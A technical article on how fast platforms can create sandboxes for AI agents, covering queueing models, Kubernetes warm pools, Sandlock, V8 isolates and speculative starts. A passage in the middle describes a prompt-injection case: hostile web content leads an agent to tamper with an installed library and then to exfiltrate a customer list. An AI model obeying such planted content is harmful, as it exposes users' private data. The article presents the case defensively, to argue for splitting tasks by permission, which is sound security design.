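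The formula describes a machine on which 60 milliseconds of each container's creation can run for only one container at a time. Waiting for a global lock would produce this pattern. The cgroup steps timed in *TrEnv-X* take 26 to 82 milliseconds in total, which roughly matches, but Cadden and colleagues did not trace what caused their 60 milliseconds.

A rule from queueing theory shows what happens as requests approach the ceiling. Little's law states that the average number of jobs in progress equals the average arrival rate multiplied by the average time each job takes:

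N = λT.

If ten customers a minute enter a shop and each stays for three minutes, the shop holds 30 customers on average. This relationship, Little's law, holds even if customers arrive irregularly, provided that, over time, as many leave as enter.

For containers, the time *T* itself depends on the number in progress. Putting the SEUSS formula into Little's law, with times in seconds, gives N = λ(0.481 + 0.060N), and solving for *N* gives

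N = 0.481λ / (1 − 0.060λ).

| Requests per second | Creations in progress | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4 | 0.7 s |
| 10 | 12 | 1.2 s |
| 15 | 72 | 4.8 s |
| 16 | 192 | 12 s |
| 20 | grows without limit | grows without limit |

Going from 5 to 10 requests per second adds half a second to each creation, while going from 15 to 16 adds more than seven seconds. As the rate nears 16.7, the denominator approaches zero and the number of creations in progress grows without limit. At 20 requests per second, the machine falls behind by at least 3.3 containers every second, or 2,000 in ten minutes. The backlog shrinks only when requests arrive more slowly than the machine can create containers.

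These figures are calculated from old hardware and software, and the rows above 16 creations in progress extend the formula beyond what Cadden and colleagues tested. The ceiling is too high even for their machine, because the 60 milliseconds describes growth in the *minimum* creation time, and a typical container takes longer. When the team filled the machine using all 16 processors, creating 3,000 containers took 569 seconds, or about 5.3 per second, which is less than half of the 11.1 per second that the formula gives.

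Crowding explains part of the gap. Creating 3,000 containers at 11.1 per second would take 270 seconds. If the 541 milliseconds rises steadily to 1.9 seconds as the machine fills up, the total becomes about 400 seconds. Most of the remaining 169 seconds probably comes from the difference between minimum and typical times.

A higher request rate also means more sandboxes running at once. By Little's law, if ten sandboxes start every second and each lives for five minutes, the platform holds 3,000 at any time. On the SEUSS machine, that would fill the memory and more than triple the time to create a single sandbox. A request rate that looks safe in the table may therefore be too high once sandboxes accumulate.

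Nobody seems to have repeated the SEUSS experiment on a current kernel and published how much delay each simultaneous creation adds. The measurements from 2026 show that the slowdown persists, but most come from whole clusters, where factors other than the kernel can also delay a container's start.

### Starting many pods across a cluster

Goyal and colleagues found that a single pod on one of LinkedIn's GPU servers was ready 19.8 seconds after its creation, but that the time rose to 47.5 seconds when eight started together. They attribute the increase to competition between the pods' preparatory containers, which stalled after fetching credentials. The server still produced pods faster overall, at one every 6 seconds instead of one every 20. But each extra pod added about 4 seconds to the wait, compared with 60 milliseconds in SEUSS, where set-up was also much shorter to begin with.

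Spreading pods over many servers reduces the load on each one, but the requests still pass through central services that all the servers share. In Kubernetes, these services are called the control plane. A request to create a pod goes to an API server, and admission webhooks, small programs that check or change requests, must approve it. A scheduler then chooses a server, and the network software gives the pod an address. Any of these services can become the bottleneck while most of the processors in the cluster are idle.

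*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon dealt with this while training coding agents. Its system created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks. During one group of training runs, creations averaged 1.8 per second, but when two runs started together, 132 requests arrived in one second. A platform whose average rate is well below its ceiling may still be unable to handle such a burst.

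Sandman releases the requests at a steady pace. At the 20 to 25 creations per second that Amazon used in its largest test, a burst of 132 takes about six seconds to clear. In that test, up to 11,858 sandboxes were alive at once, and half of them were ready within 5 to 7 seconds of their creation. The containers were very small, and their image was already on the servers.

The slowest starts took much longer. During one period of a little over two hours, the 99th percentile start time reached 102 seconds, and about a fifth to a quarter of new pods failed to get a network address at the first attempt. Yan and colleagues suspected that too many pods were landing on the same servers, so they created two batches of 1,000 pods at ten per second. Under Kubernetes's default placement, one server received 65 pods, 254 pods failed to get an address at the first attempt, and the 99th percentile was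 57 seconds. When the team asked for an even spread, no server received more than three pods, every pod got an address at the first attempt, and the 99th percentile was 8 seconds. They ran each batch only once, so changing conditions in the cluster may account for some of the difference.

Spreading helped the typical sandbox much less. The median wait from request to readiness fell only from 61.8 to 56.2 seconds, because requests in both batches spent a median of 50 seconds in Sandman's own queue. With pacing, the backlog that Little's law predicts still forms, but in a queue where waiting requests don't overload anything.

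A burst of requests can reduce the number of sandboxes that a cluster delivers if the requests aren't paced. Yan and colleagues sent 10,000 requests at once to several systems, including Agent Sandbox. With Agent Sandbox's default client, only 1,124 sandboxes became usable, and 2,570 were still running after the client had finished. Automatic retries raised the number of usable sandboxes to 6,459, and adding pacing raised it to all 10,000. Sandman, the team's own system, delivered 10,000 in 308 seconds, or about 32 per second, while a carefully tuned Agent Sandbox took 547 seconds. The team spent more effort tuning Sandman and ran most configurations only once, so the speeds are less reliable evidence than the failures. Earlier versions of Sandman also failed requests when they tried to create 100 to 200 sandboxes per second.

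Retries can make an overload worse. If a caller gives up after waiting too long, Kubernetes may still finish creating its sandbox, and the caller's second attempt creates another. In one stress test, the cluster had at least 4,181 more live pods than agents to use them. Sandman now tracks every creation that Kubernetes has accepted. If a sandbox is ready only after its caller has given up, Sandman either saves it for another request or deletes it.

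A crowded cluster also slows individual starts for reasons unrelated to a server's kernel. An earlier version of Sandman gave each sandbox its own Service, a Kubernetes object that provides a stable network name, so Kubernetes had to update its routing before an agent could connect. Even with sandboxes created in advance, the median time to the first successful command was 2.3 seconds, compared with 0.05 seconds when agents used the pod's address directly. By default, Kubernetes also sets environment variables in each new container to describe the existing Services. In Amazon's cluster, each container received about 23,400 of these variables.

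Renting sandboxes from a hosted platform moves these limits to the provider, which enforces them as quotas. Amazon's team first used AgentCore's code-execution tool, whose default quotas allowed 1,000 simultaneous sessions and 30 calls per second for starting sessions, stopping them and running code. AWS granted the team higher limits for starting sessions and running code. But when many training tasks ended together, calls to stop sessions reached about 117 per second, including retries, and tasks timed out while waiting to replace old sandboxes.

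## How often does an agent need a fresh sandbox?

How fast a platform must create sandboxes depends on how many agents it runs and how much work it puts in each sandbox. If *A* agents are active and each needs a new sandbox every *t* seconds, the platform must create *A*/*t* sandboxes per second. For example, 1,000 agents that each make a tool call every 10 seconds need 100 new sandboxes per second if every call gets its own.

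| One new sandbox per | Interval for each agent | Creations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | 10 s | 100 |
| Eight-minute task | 480 s | 2.1 |
| 20-minute session | 1,200 s | 0.83 |

The machine that Cadden and colleagues tested created about 5.3 containers per second as it filled up. One such machine could keep up with a sandbox per task or per session. A sandbox per call would require creating 100 containers per second, which would take 19 such machines doing nothing else, and the platform would also have to destroy containers at the same rate.

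Using a new sandbox for each call saves memory, because each sandbox exists only while a tool runs. If each lasts 2.5 seconds, an average of 250 exist at any time, by Little's law. With one sandbox per session, all 1,000 agents hold one, even while they wait for the model.

### How much of the time goes on starting

The share of a sandbox's life that goes on starting it is

overhead share = start / (start + work).

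The table applies this to a start of half a second and to one of 22 seconds, the median for LinkedIn's GPU pods.

| Work done in the sandbox | Share with a 0.5 s start | Share with a 22 s start |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms script | 91% | 99.8% |
| 0.3 s tool call | 63% | 99% |
| 5 s shell command | 9% | 81% |
| 20-minute session | 0.04% | 1.8% |

Half a second is optimistic for some coding agents. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code on 144 software-repair tasks, each in its own container. The median task took 8.1 minutes. Starting the container and the agent took 31 to 48% of task time, excluding image downloads.

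Image size mattered here, unlike in Khan's test, which used much smaller images. These images were 2.9 to 17.3 GB, and Podman, the container engine, had to remap the user identities attached to their files, which takes longer for larger images. Zheng and colleagues conclude that such large images rule out starting an extra container for a single tool call. That conclusion follows for their set-up but would be much weaker for a platform that avoided the remapping.

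### How long tool calls last

Several teams have measured what agents do during a session. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,265 logged sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex for their own work, with about 432,500 tool calls in total. The median call took 0.3 seconds, but the average was 18.4 seconds because a few calls ran for minutes or hours. The 4% of calls that lasted longer than a minute took up 85% of the time spent in tools.

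In the tasks that Zheng and colleagues timed, shell commands took 4 to 6 seconds on average, with most of that time spent running tests. Reading or editing a file took less than half a second. Starting a new container for each file edit would therefore take longer than the edit itself.

In the TraceLab logs, the average user request took 4.3 minutes and 10.8 tool calls. If each call had to wait half a second for a fresh sandbox to start, the request would take 5.4 seconds longer, or about 2%, which the developer might hardly notice. If each start took 22 seconds, the request would take nearly twice as long. These estimates assume that the calls run one after another, as most of them did.

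Even the half-second start would matter for the platform. By the same averages, an agent working on a request makes one call every 24 seconds, so 1,000 such agents would need about 42 new sandboxes per second. That is less than half the rate in the first table, but far more than one machine in the SEUSS test could supply. The logs come from the research team's own circle, so other users' agents may make calls more or less often.

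The number of calls also depends on the model. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, ran Claude Code with two openly available models on five sets of test tasks. Most combinations averaged 12 to 62 turns per task, where a turn is one round of tool calls and their results. On data-analysis tasks, Google's Gemma 4 averaged 18.0 turns with its reasoning mode on. With reasoning off, it averaged 108.8 and once reached 786.

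The long runs came mainly from failed edits. Without reasoning, the model attempted 2,757 edits on those tasks and kept trying even though 95.4% failed. An agent stuck in such a loop would keep requesting new sandboxes on a platform that creates one per call, but would only hold the same sandbox for longer on a platform that creates one per session.

### Idle time

A session's sandbox is idle most of the time. In the TraceLab logs, 92.3% of session time was spent waiting for the user, 3.3% running the model and 4.8% running tools. Much of the waiting came from a few sessions that developers left open for days. When Zhu and colleagues capped each pause at an hour, the share for tools rose to 21.2%.

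Agents in training have no user to wait for, but their sandboxes are mostly idle too. At DeepSeek, Huang and colleagues found that about 90% of sandboxes averaged no more than 5% of their requested processor capacity over their lifetimes. The median lifetime was 17.4 minutes for containers and 15.5 minutes for microVMs, close to the 20-minute session in the example above. One in a hundred sandboxes lasted more than three hours.

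Idle sandboxes still cost money if the platform reserves processors and memory for them. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculated the cost of running agents on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks. Sandboxes accounted for 16.4% of the total with the model GPT-6 Sol, 33.5% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 74.2% with GPT-6 Luna. The team expects this share to grow because model prices have fallen quickly while processor rental prices have stayed about the same.

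Their system, TideSand, puts more sandboxes on a server than it could run if all were busy at once. It holds back a model's reply until the server has enough free capacity for the tool call in it. To the agent, this looks the same as a slow model. TideSand completed 3.8 to 10 times as much work as a system that reserved each sandbox's full resources. Wu and colleagues' system cut the memory use of agents' microVMs by 34 to 45%, and the agents took 1 to 5% longer. Both results weaken the case for destroying a sandbox after every call to free its resources.

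### Tools that can share a container

Some tools don't even need a separate sandbox for each user. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that answer questions from a stored document collection, search the web, or write code. For document retrieval and web search, one long-lived tool container served all requests. Each coding request got its own container, so that its commands and files could not interfere with those of other requests.

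The difference makes sense because a coding tool runs whatever code the model writes, while a retrieval tool runs the same code for everyone and takes only a query from the model. Memory use is another reason for it. The coding containers averaged 2 to 73 MB, but the retrieval container averaged up to 98 GB because it kept its whole index in memory, so a third copy would not have fitted on the 216 GB test machine.

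Local tools took 62% of the total time in retrieval, 39% in coding and 10.5% in web search. The more time requests spend in a shared container, the more they compete for its processors. When the request rate rose from 0.5 to 6 per second, one retrieval benchmark became 13.1 times slower, while one web search benchmark slowed by only 4%. Sharing also puts several users' queries and results in one container, where a bug in the tool could mix them up.

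DeepSeek also shares containers among short jobs that need no earlier files, such as compiling a program or checking an answer to a programming exercise. It creates the containers in advance and cleans up after each job. This avoids creating a container for every call, but one job may leave something behind for the next.

### One sandbox per session

The main argument for keeping a sandbox throughout a session is that later steps build on earlier ones. The accounting firm's agent might install a library that reads PDF files, extract figures from 200 invoices and then compare them with the ledger. If each call got a new sandbox, the platform would have to bring the library and the extracted figures into every one. Any database the agent had started would be gone, along with the data its Python session held in memory.

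Preparing the environment in advance can't remove all of this work, because agents often add packages as they go. Based on the import times Sivaraman and colleagues measured, a call that has to re-import a large library may also spend more time on the import than on starting the container.

Keeping the sandbox also means that one start serves many tool calls. The median TraceLab session had 25 tool calls, and the average was 101. In an example from Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* documentation, the program that calls the model runs outside the sandbox, one sandbox handles all the session's tool calls, and activity extends the sandbox's time limit. TrueFoundry, a company that hosts agents, also keeps files across turns and stops the sandbox after five minutes without activity.

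With such limits, a long conversation can use several sandboxes. In the TraceLab logs, the average session had about eight pauses, and one pause in ten lasted more than 20 minutes. AgentCore's default idle limit is 15 minutes, so the average session would need roughly one extra sandbox, which is still far fewer than 101 creations.

Memory use also builds up in long-lived sandboxes. In 85% of the tasks that Zheng and colleagues ran with Claude Haiku 4.5, and 97% of those with GLM-4.7-Flash, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row. The repeated runs left up to 502 MB of memory in use. A memory limit that is high enough for the first run may be too low for the fifth, which is then killed, and the agent loses its work.

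### The case for a finer boundary

Suppose the retailer's agent reads a hostile web page early in a session and runs a script that alters one of the installed Python libraries. Later, the agent uses that library to process the retailer's customer list. The attacker's code can now read the list without escaping the sandbox. A new sandbox for the later step would have had the original library.

How much this helps depends on what the platform carries over to each new sandbox. If it copies the working folder so that the agent can continue, it also copies any file the attacker planted there. The hostile text may also remain in the model's context after the sandbox is destroyed.

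*Sandlock* therefore argues for dividing a task into stages with different permissions. It draws on programmer Simon Willison's warning about agents that can read private data, take in untrusted content and send data out. An attacker who controls the content can tell such an agent to send out the private data. The accounting firm could let one stage read the ledger without network access and another fetch exchange rates without access to the ledger. Hostile text on the exchange-rate page could then mislead the second stage but could not make it read the ledger.

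Separate permissions don't guarantee that the data passing between stages is sound. An attacker who controls the exchange-rate stage can still make it return false rates. The developer also has to find a workable way to divide the task, and some steps need private data, outside content and the network together. Still, separate permissions restrict what a misled model can do, which is a stronger reason for fine boundaries than cleanliness alone. This approach requires many boundaries per task, so it is practical only if each one adds little overhead.

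### Confining a process with Sandlock

Sandlock restricts an ordinary Linux process instead of building a container around it. The process needs no image, cgroup or namespaces of its own, and the user needs no administrator rights. The developer lists the files, network addresses and resources that a command may use. Sandlock starts a new process, applies the restrictions and runs the command in it.

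The kernel enforces every rule it can decide in advance. Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a process limit its own access, covers files and some network ports, and a system call filter blocks other dangerous operations. Some decisions depend on what the program does as it runs, such as which address it tries to reach. For these, the kernel pauses the system call and passes it to a supervisor, a separate process outside the restrictions. The supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself, so the program can't substitute another address after the check. Sandlock can also capture a command's file changes and let the developer keep or discard them.

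On a six-core workstation, running a command that only prints a line took about 6 milliseconds with Sandlock, 5 milliseconds more than without it. Docker took about 44 times as long. With a 5-millisecond start, overhead falls from 91% to 9% of the total run time for a 50-millisecond script.

Avoiding cgroups and namespaces should also avoid much of the waiting for kernel locks that slows containers when many start together. The published tests do not measure simultaneous starts directly. In the closest test, Sandlock copied an already initialized process 1,000 times in about 530 milliseconds, or roughly 1,900 copies per second.

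Sandlock's weakness is that its sandboxes share a kernel. Its threat model excludes kernel flaws and leaks through shared hardware, and its developers recommend microVMs to separate customers who may attack each other. Its memory limit is weaker than a cgroup's because a supervisor enforces it by counting requests for memory, and hostile code may be able to bypass that counting. Sandlock also needs Linux 6.12 or later.

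A hosted platform could use both, running each session in its own microVM and confining each command inside it with Sandlock. In the opening example, the platform would create 0.83 microVMs and confine 100 processes per second. The microVM would separate customers, and Sandlock would limit what each command could reach.

### V8 isolates

Cloudflare offers another lightweight sandbox, the V8 isolate, for agents that can do their work in JavaScript. V8 is the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and an isolate is an instance of it with its own memory. Many isolates can run in a single operating-system process, so a new one doesn't need its own container or kernel.

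In March 2026, Cloudflare opened a test version of Dynamic Workers, which runs code in an isolate as soon as a model has written it. In the company's announcement, *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster*, Varda, Pai and Gupta report that an isolate starts in a few milliseconds and uses a few megabytes of memory. They propose creating a new isolate for each request and discarding it afterwards, and they set no limit on the creation rate. These are the vendor's figures, and the announcement describes no test behind its title's comparison with containers.

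Isolates suit a narrower range of work. An agent can't use one to install system packages or run a project's usual build tools, because an isolate is not a Linux machine. Cloudflare supports Python and WebAssembly, a compact format for compiled programs, as well as JavaScript, but says JavaScript loads and runs much faster for short scripts. Isolates work best for code that calls other services, such as a script that fetches messages and filters them by sender. One such script can also replace several tool calls, which reduces the number of sandboxes a task needs.

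Varda and colleagues acknowledge that security bugs are more common in V8 than in typical hypervisors. Cloudflare therefore adds measures such as a second sandbox around the isolates, hardware protection for memory, patching within hours of a fix, and separating customers by assessed risk. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether these measures make an isolate as safe as a microVM, and the company's long experience with hostile code is only partial evidence that they do.

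Cloudflare set a fee of $0.002 per day for each different program loaded, plus charges for processor time and for each run, but waived the loading fee during the test period. At 100 new programs per second, the loading fee would come to $17,280 a day. For the average TraceLab request, which makes 10.8 tool calls, it would be about two cents, compared with $1.01 for the model at list prices. This supports Cloudflare's view that the fee is usually negligible compared with the cost of the model, though it would be a larger share of the total with a cheaper model.

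### Creating the sandbox on first use

A platform can also wait to create a sandbox until the agent needs one. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company changed its hosted agents to work this way. At first, the harness ran inside the container, so the model could not begin until the container was ready. Every session had to copy the user's code and start its processes, even if the agent only answered a question.

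Anthropic moved the harness out of the container and began creating containers as part of a tool call. The median time until the model produced its first text fell by about 60%, and the 95th percentile fell by more than 90%. Anthropic doesn't give the times in seconds. The measurement ends at the first text, so in sessions that run code, some of the saving is a delay moved to the first tool call.

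TrueFoundry likewise creates a sandbox only when the agent has to run code or work with files. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* guide advises developers not to use one if a task needs only a short answer and no persistent files.

This reduces the creation rate most for agents that mainly talk. At least a quarter of the requests in the TraceLab logs involved no tool call, but three quarters of the sessions had eight or more. Nearly every coding session will therefore eventually need its sandbox, and the user will wait for it unless the platform prepares it in time. SpecBox, by Zhang and colleagues, does this by starting the most likely sandbox while the model is still writing its request.

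## How large must a warm pool be, and what does it cost?

A platform can also keep a warm pool, which is a stock of sandboxes created before anyone asks for them. When the accounting firm's agent needs a sandbox, the platform hands over one from the pool and starts building a replacement. In the simplest kind of pool, the platform gives out each sandbox once and then destroys it, so no customer receives one that another has used.

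With such a pool, the platform still builds one sandbox for every request, but it does so earlier so that the customer doesn't have to wait. If requests keep arriving faster than the platform can build sandboxes, any pool eventually runs out.

### From template to claim

Kubernetes' Agent Sandbox uses three kinds of object, according to its *Warm Pool Quickstart*. A SandboxTemplate is the administrator's blueprint for sandboxes. One of the supplied templates runs its sandboxes under gVisor and blocks all outgoing traffic except name lookups. A SandboxWarmPool refers to a template and sets how many sandboxes to keep ready. A SandboxClaim is a user's request for one of them. A controller repeatedly compares the number of sandboxes in the pool with the number set, and creates another after a claim takes one.

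A sandbox in the pool has no owner yet, so anything specific to a customer has to be added after the sandbox is claimed, which is called late binding. OpenShell, an open-source system for running agents in sandboxes, uses each sandbox's ID when issuing access tokens, but the pool's controller creates sandboxes without IDs. Malani, who drafted a design for OpenShell's pools, proposed deriving the identity from the claim and described this as the design's one security-sensitive change. Another OpenShell proposal would assign the IDs in advance and hide these sandboxes from users until someone claims them. Under this proposal, a sandbox would receive the customer's credentials and access rules when it is claimed, because the helper program inside it can already accept new ones while running.

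A claimed sandbox also has to receive the user's code before it can run it. Crabbox's *Agent Sandbox Provider* describes how Crabbox, a tool that runs a developer's commands on remote machines, claims a sandbox, waits until it is ready, copies the project's files into it as an archive and only then runs the command. For a large project, the copying may take longer than the claim. OpenShell reports about 0.1 seconds for a claim and more than 4 seconds for a cold start, even with the image already on the server, but neither figure measures how soon a user's own code can run. Requests that match no pool still need a cold start.

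### Calculating the size

If requests arrive at a rate of *a* per second and each replacement sandbox takes *R* seconds to build, then by Little's law an average of *aR* sandboxes are being built at any moment. With 20 requests per second and a build time of 5 seconds, the average is 100 sandboxes.

A pool of exactly 100 would often be empty, because requests don't arrive evenly. The Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang solved the same problem for telephone exchanges, where callers hang up if every line is busy. A sandbox being rebuilt corresponds to a busy line. With *N* places in the pool and *A* = *aR*, the chance that a request finds no sandbox ready is

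B(N, A) = (Aᴺ/N!) / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᴺ/N!).

This is the Erlang B formula. For *A* = 100 it gives:

| Places in the pool | Requests that find it empty |
|---|---|
| 100 | 7.6% |
| 116 | 1.16% |
| 117 | 0.98% |

Keeping the miss rate below 1% therefore requires 117 places. On average, about 99 of them are being refilled and only 18 hold a ready sandbox.

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that each refill begins immediately and isn't slowed by the others. Individual refill times may vary as long as their average stays at 5 seconds. The formula also assumes that a request arriving when the pool is empty gets its own cold start elsewhere. If such requests wait for the next replacement instead, they take sandboxes that later requests would have used, so about 5% of requests arrive when a pool of 117 is empty. Keeping that share below 1% takes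 a pool of 125.

For comparison, LinkedIn's Firepool, which can also reuse sandboxes, serves 94.7% of requests warm.

### Bursts and slower refills

The assumption most likely to fail is that *R* stays the same, because a burst of claims sets off a burst of refills, which slow each other down. If the pool stays at 117 places and requests continue at 20 per second, slower refills have a large effect:

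| Refill time | Average demand for refills, *aR* | Requests that find the pool empty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 100 | 1.0% |
| 6 s | 120 | 8.5% |
| 10 s | 200 | 42% |

Increasing the refill time by one second raises the miss rate more than eightfold. The formula still underestimates the miss rate here, because cold starts for missed requests usually compete with refills for the same servers and slow the refills further.

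Bursts of requests can also make the calculated pool too small. In Amazon's training runs, 132 requests once arrived within one second. A pool of 117 sandboxes with 18 ready would have left about 114 of those requests waiting. To serve them all without a wait, the pool would need roughly 132 ready sandboxes on top of the 100 being rebuilt, or about twice the calculated size.

Resizing the pool automatically helps when demand changes slowly, but it is far too slow for a burst that lasts a second. Agent Sandbox's *SandboxWarmPool Scaling with HPA (GKE Specific)* includes a timed log from Kubernetes' autoscaler, set to keep between 10 and 100 sandboxes. The autoscaler took 76 seconds from the first new claims in the log to raise the target to 100. The target stayed there for more than three minutes after the measured claim rate had fallen to zero.

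The autoscaler also overshot. Claims were arriving at about one per second, and with a 5-second refill time, 11 sandboxes would have kept misses below 1%. The example sets the autoscaler's target at 0.5 claims per second, but adding sandboxes doesn't lower the claim rate. At a steady one claim per second, the measured rate stays at twice the target, so the autoscaler keeps doubling the pool until it reaches the limit. A better rule would calculate the pool size from the claim rate and the current refill time.

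Large refills can also overload the controller. According to Agent Sandbox, releases up to 0.5.3 had a bug that made the controller create too many sandboxes when filling deep pools. The project's library for training and evaluation runs now fills pools in waves of at most 1,000 sandboxes by default and waits for each wave to be ready before starting the next.

### Sizing a pool for a known batch

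Training and evaluation jobs are easier to plan because the operator knows the tasks in advance and limits how many run at once. The same library divides that limit among the images in proportion to their shares of the tasks, with at least one sandbox per image. In its example of 100 tasks spread unevenly over eight images, preparing a sandbox for every task, up to 32 per image, takes 92 pods. Dividing the limit this way takes 11 pods when eight tasks run at once and 32 pods when 32 do.

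More sandboxes can still shorten the wait when many attempts at one problem start together. In a test with ten problems and eight 15-second attempts at each, having one sandbox ready per attempt cut the slowest claims from 9 to 6 seconds. The total time for the batch hardly changed, because the limit on simultaneous tasks determined it. Some claims still took 6 seconds, so a full pool doesn't guarantee an instant start.

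### Google's figures for Agent Sandbox

Google offers Agent Sandbox on Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), its hosted Kubernetes service. At launch, Royal (2025) promised in *Introducing Agent Sandbox* that warm pools would bring start times below one second, up to 90% better than cold starts. In *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone*, Royal and Hockin (2026) put the rate at 300 sandboxes per second per cluster, with 90% of allocations finished within 200 milliseconds.

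Those 200 milliseconds cover allocating a sandbox that already exists. The announcement doesn't give the pool's size or how long the cluster can sustain 300 allocations per second. If the cluster could create only 32 sandboxes per second, as Amazon's Sandman did in one test, a pool of 1,000 would run out in less than four seconds at that allocation rate.

*GKE Agent Sandbox Cuts RL Cold-Starts to Seconds* (Cross, 2026), which Google published in September 2026, gives figures for reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts many tasks and learns from the results. It reports that the time to the first command fell from 45–85 seconds to 1–9 seconds, and the longest wait from 7.5 minutes to under 10 seconds. These are Google's own benchmarks, and they are closer to what a user experiences than the 200-millisecond figure is. But the system also reused pods between attempts, so the warm pool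 may not explain the whole improvement. The baseline of 45 seconds or more also suggests that the cold starts included other delays besides building a container, such as downloading images or waiting for servers.

Google has also reported a much higher rate for a different system. *gVisor sandboxes for Ray clusters on GKE* (Kim and Moritz, 2026) reports that Ray, which distributes programs over many machines, can scale to 100,000 gVisor sandboxes in 17.3 seconds on thousands of servers. If there were 2,000 servers, each would start about three sandboxes per second. The result shows how widely the work can be distributed, but little about how fast a single server is.

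### Separate pools for each image

The retailer's agent can't use a sandbox prepared with the accounting firm's software, so a platform normally needs a pool for each image. Several small pools need more sandboxes than one large pool, because a surplus in one can't cover a shortage in another. Dividing the same 20 requests per second equally among more images, with a 5-second refill and fewer than 1% misses, gives:

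| Images | Requests per second for each | Places per pool | Places in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 117 | 117 |
| 20 | 1 | 11 | 220 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 5 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 1 | 10,000 |

In the last row, each image is requested about once every eight minutes, and its only sandbox is idle 99% of the time. A platform can avoid this by keeping pools only for popular images, but requests for the rest will then have cold starts. It can also use one large image that suits most agents, like the shared data-science image that Sivaraman and colleagues tested.

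Disk space also limits warm pools, because the images for all the pools have to fit on the servers. To save space, Agent Sandbox's library can keep pools for just a few images at a time and switch to the next images as tasks finish. It can also prepare the next group while the current one runs, which hides the download time when each image serves one task. With many attempts per image, preparing ahead raised the total time from 55 to 97 seconds in one measurement, because the larger pools left room for fewer images at once.

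The library can also place a pool's sandboxes on the same server, so only the first has to download the image. This risks the kind of crowding that slowed starts in Amazon's cluster.

### Idle memory and outdated sandboxes

The relative cost of a warm pool depends on how long each sandbox is used after leaving it. If 20 sessions start per second and each lasts 20 minutes, 24,000 sandboxes are in use at any time, and a pool of 117 adds about 0.5%. If each sandbox instead serves a single 2.5-second tool call, only 50 are in use, and the pool is more than twice that number.

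When sessions are long, there is therefore more to save on sandboxes already handed out than on the warm pool. Google's Williams and Nardini (2026) say in *Agents are sessions, not requests* that parking idle sessions can cut computing costs by up to 40%. Royal and Hockin describe a similar saving for the pool itself, which can be refilled from a cheaper reserve of suspended virtual machines.

Not every agent needs a ready sandbox. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Google Cloud divides agents into three groups. Real-time coding assistants need to start in under a second, interactive background agents can wait a few seconds, and scheduled research agents can wait much longer if that saves money. An operator could keep a large warm pool for the first group and none for the last.

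Sandboxes in a pool can also become outdated. If the administrator fixes a security flaw in the template, sandboxes already in the pool still contain it. This hardly matters in a busy pool. With 18 sandboxes ready and about 20 claims per second, each waits less than a second on average, and handing out the oldest first, as one of the OpenShell proposals does, keeps any from being passed over. But a rarely used pool may keep the same sandbox for hours, so the platform has to replace the pooled sandboxes after every important change. That means creating many at once, possibly while it is serving customers.

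### SpecBox and the cost of wrong guesses

SpecBox, by Zhang and colleagues, tries to get the benefit of a pool without keeping every kind of sandbox ready. It guesses which sandbox to start by reading the model's output as it appears. One component looks for words associated with each tool and acts when two match. A second compares the whole text with the tools' descriptions, which takes about 2 milliseconds. Whichever component finds a likely tool first starts the sandbox.

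This hides only as much of the start as fits into the model's remaining writing time. A sandbox that takes 20 seconds to start needs more warning, so SpecBox also uses records of past sessions to predict the tool for the next step. If *C*ᵢⱼ is the number of times tool *j* has followed tool *i*, the estimated probability that it will do so again is

Pᵢⱼ = (Cᵢⱼ + 1) / Σₖ (Cᵢₖ + 1).

Adding one to each tool's count keeps the estimate low when there are few records. Suppose there are 32 tools, and a document reader has followed a paper search in 40 cases out of 50. The estimate is (40 + 1)/(50 + 32), or 50%, so SpecBox doesn't start the reader, because its threshold is 60%. After 80 cases out of 100, the estimate is 61%, and SpecBox starts the reader. SpecBox prepares at most one sandbox per step in this way, and only if that sandbox is slow to start.

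Zhang and colleagues replayed 200 recorded multi-step sessions on a 16-core server. By the tenth turn, the average wait for a sandbox was 97 milliseconds with both kinds of prediction and 583 milliseconds without the records of past sessions. At the highest request rate, 20 per second, the 99th-percentile time for a whole session was 88.7 seconds with SpecBox and 257.2 seconds when sandboxes started on demand. SpecBox also reuses earlier tool results and moves large files faster, so better timing explains only part of that difference.

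Wrong guesses take memory and processor time from sandboxes that someone needs. When one matching word could trigger a start, SpecBox chose the wrong tool in 20 of 100 runs, and the average wait was 787 milliseconds. Requiring two matching words reduced the errors to 5 and the wait to 323 milliseconds. Requiring three reduced the errors to 3 but raised the wait to 622 milliseconds, because preparation began later.

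SpecBox's memory use peaked at 49.4 GiB, compared with 40.4 GiB for starting sandboxes on demand and 80.6 GiB for keeping every sandbox running. The paper reports a 45.9% saving over permanent sandboxes, but these peaks imply 39%. SpecBox discards unused sandboxes and runs no tool until the model requests it, so a wrong guess wastes resources but doesn't change any data.

The method suits agents that switch among many tools, each in its own sandbox. If a coding agent keeps one sandbox for the whole session, there is little to predict after the first start.

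### Unikraft's case against warm pools

Some vendors argue that faster virtual machines make pools unnecessary. Unikraft's *Running User-Built Web APIs in Milliseconds with Snapshot-Based MicroVMs* (2026) describes Indices, a company whose agents write programs that automate websites. On its previous provider, cold starts took nearly two seconds, so Indices kept a pool running around the clock and wrote complicated code to manage it. With Unikraft, a new machine boots for each call in about 6 milliseconds, and Indices has deleted the pool.

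If the refill time is 6 milliseconds, an average of only 0.12 sandboxes would be starting at any moment at 20 requests per second, which supports the argument against a warm pool. Claiming a ready sandbox from a Kubernetes pool takes 100 to 200 milliseconds, so the customer would wait longer for one than for a fresh boot.

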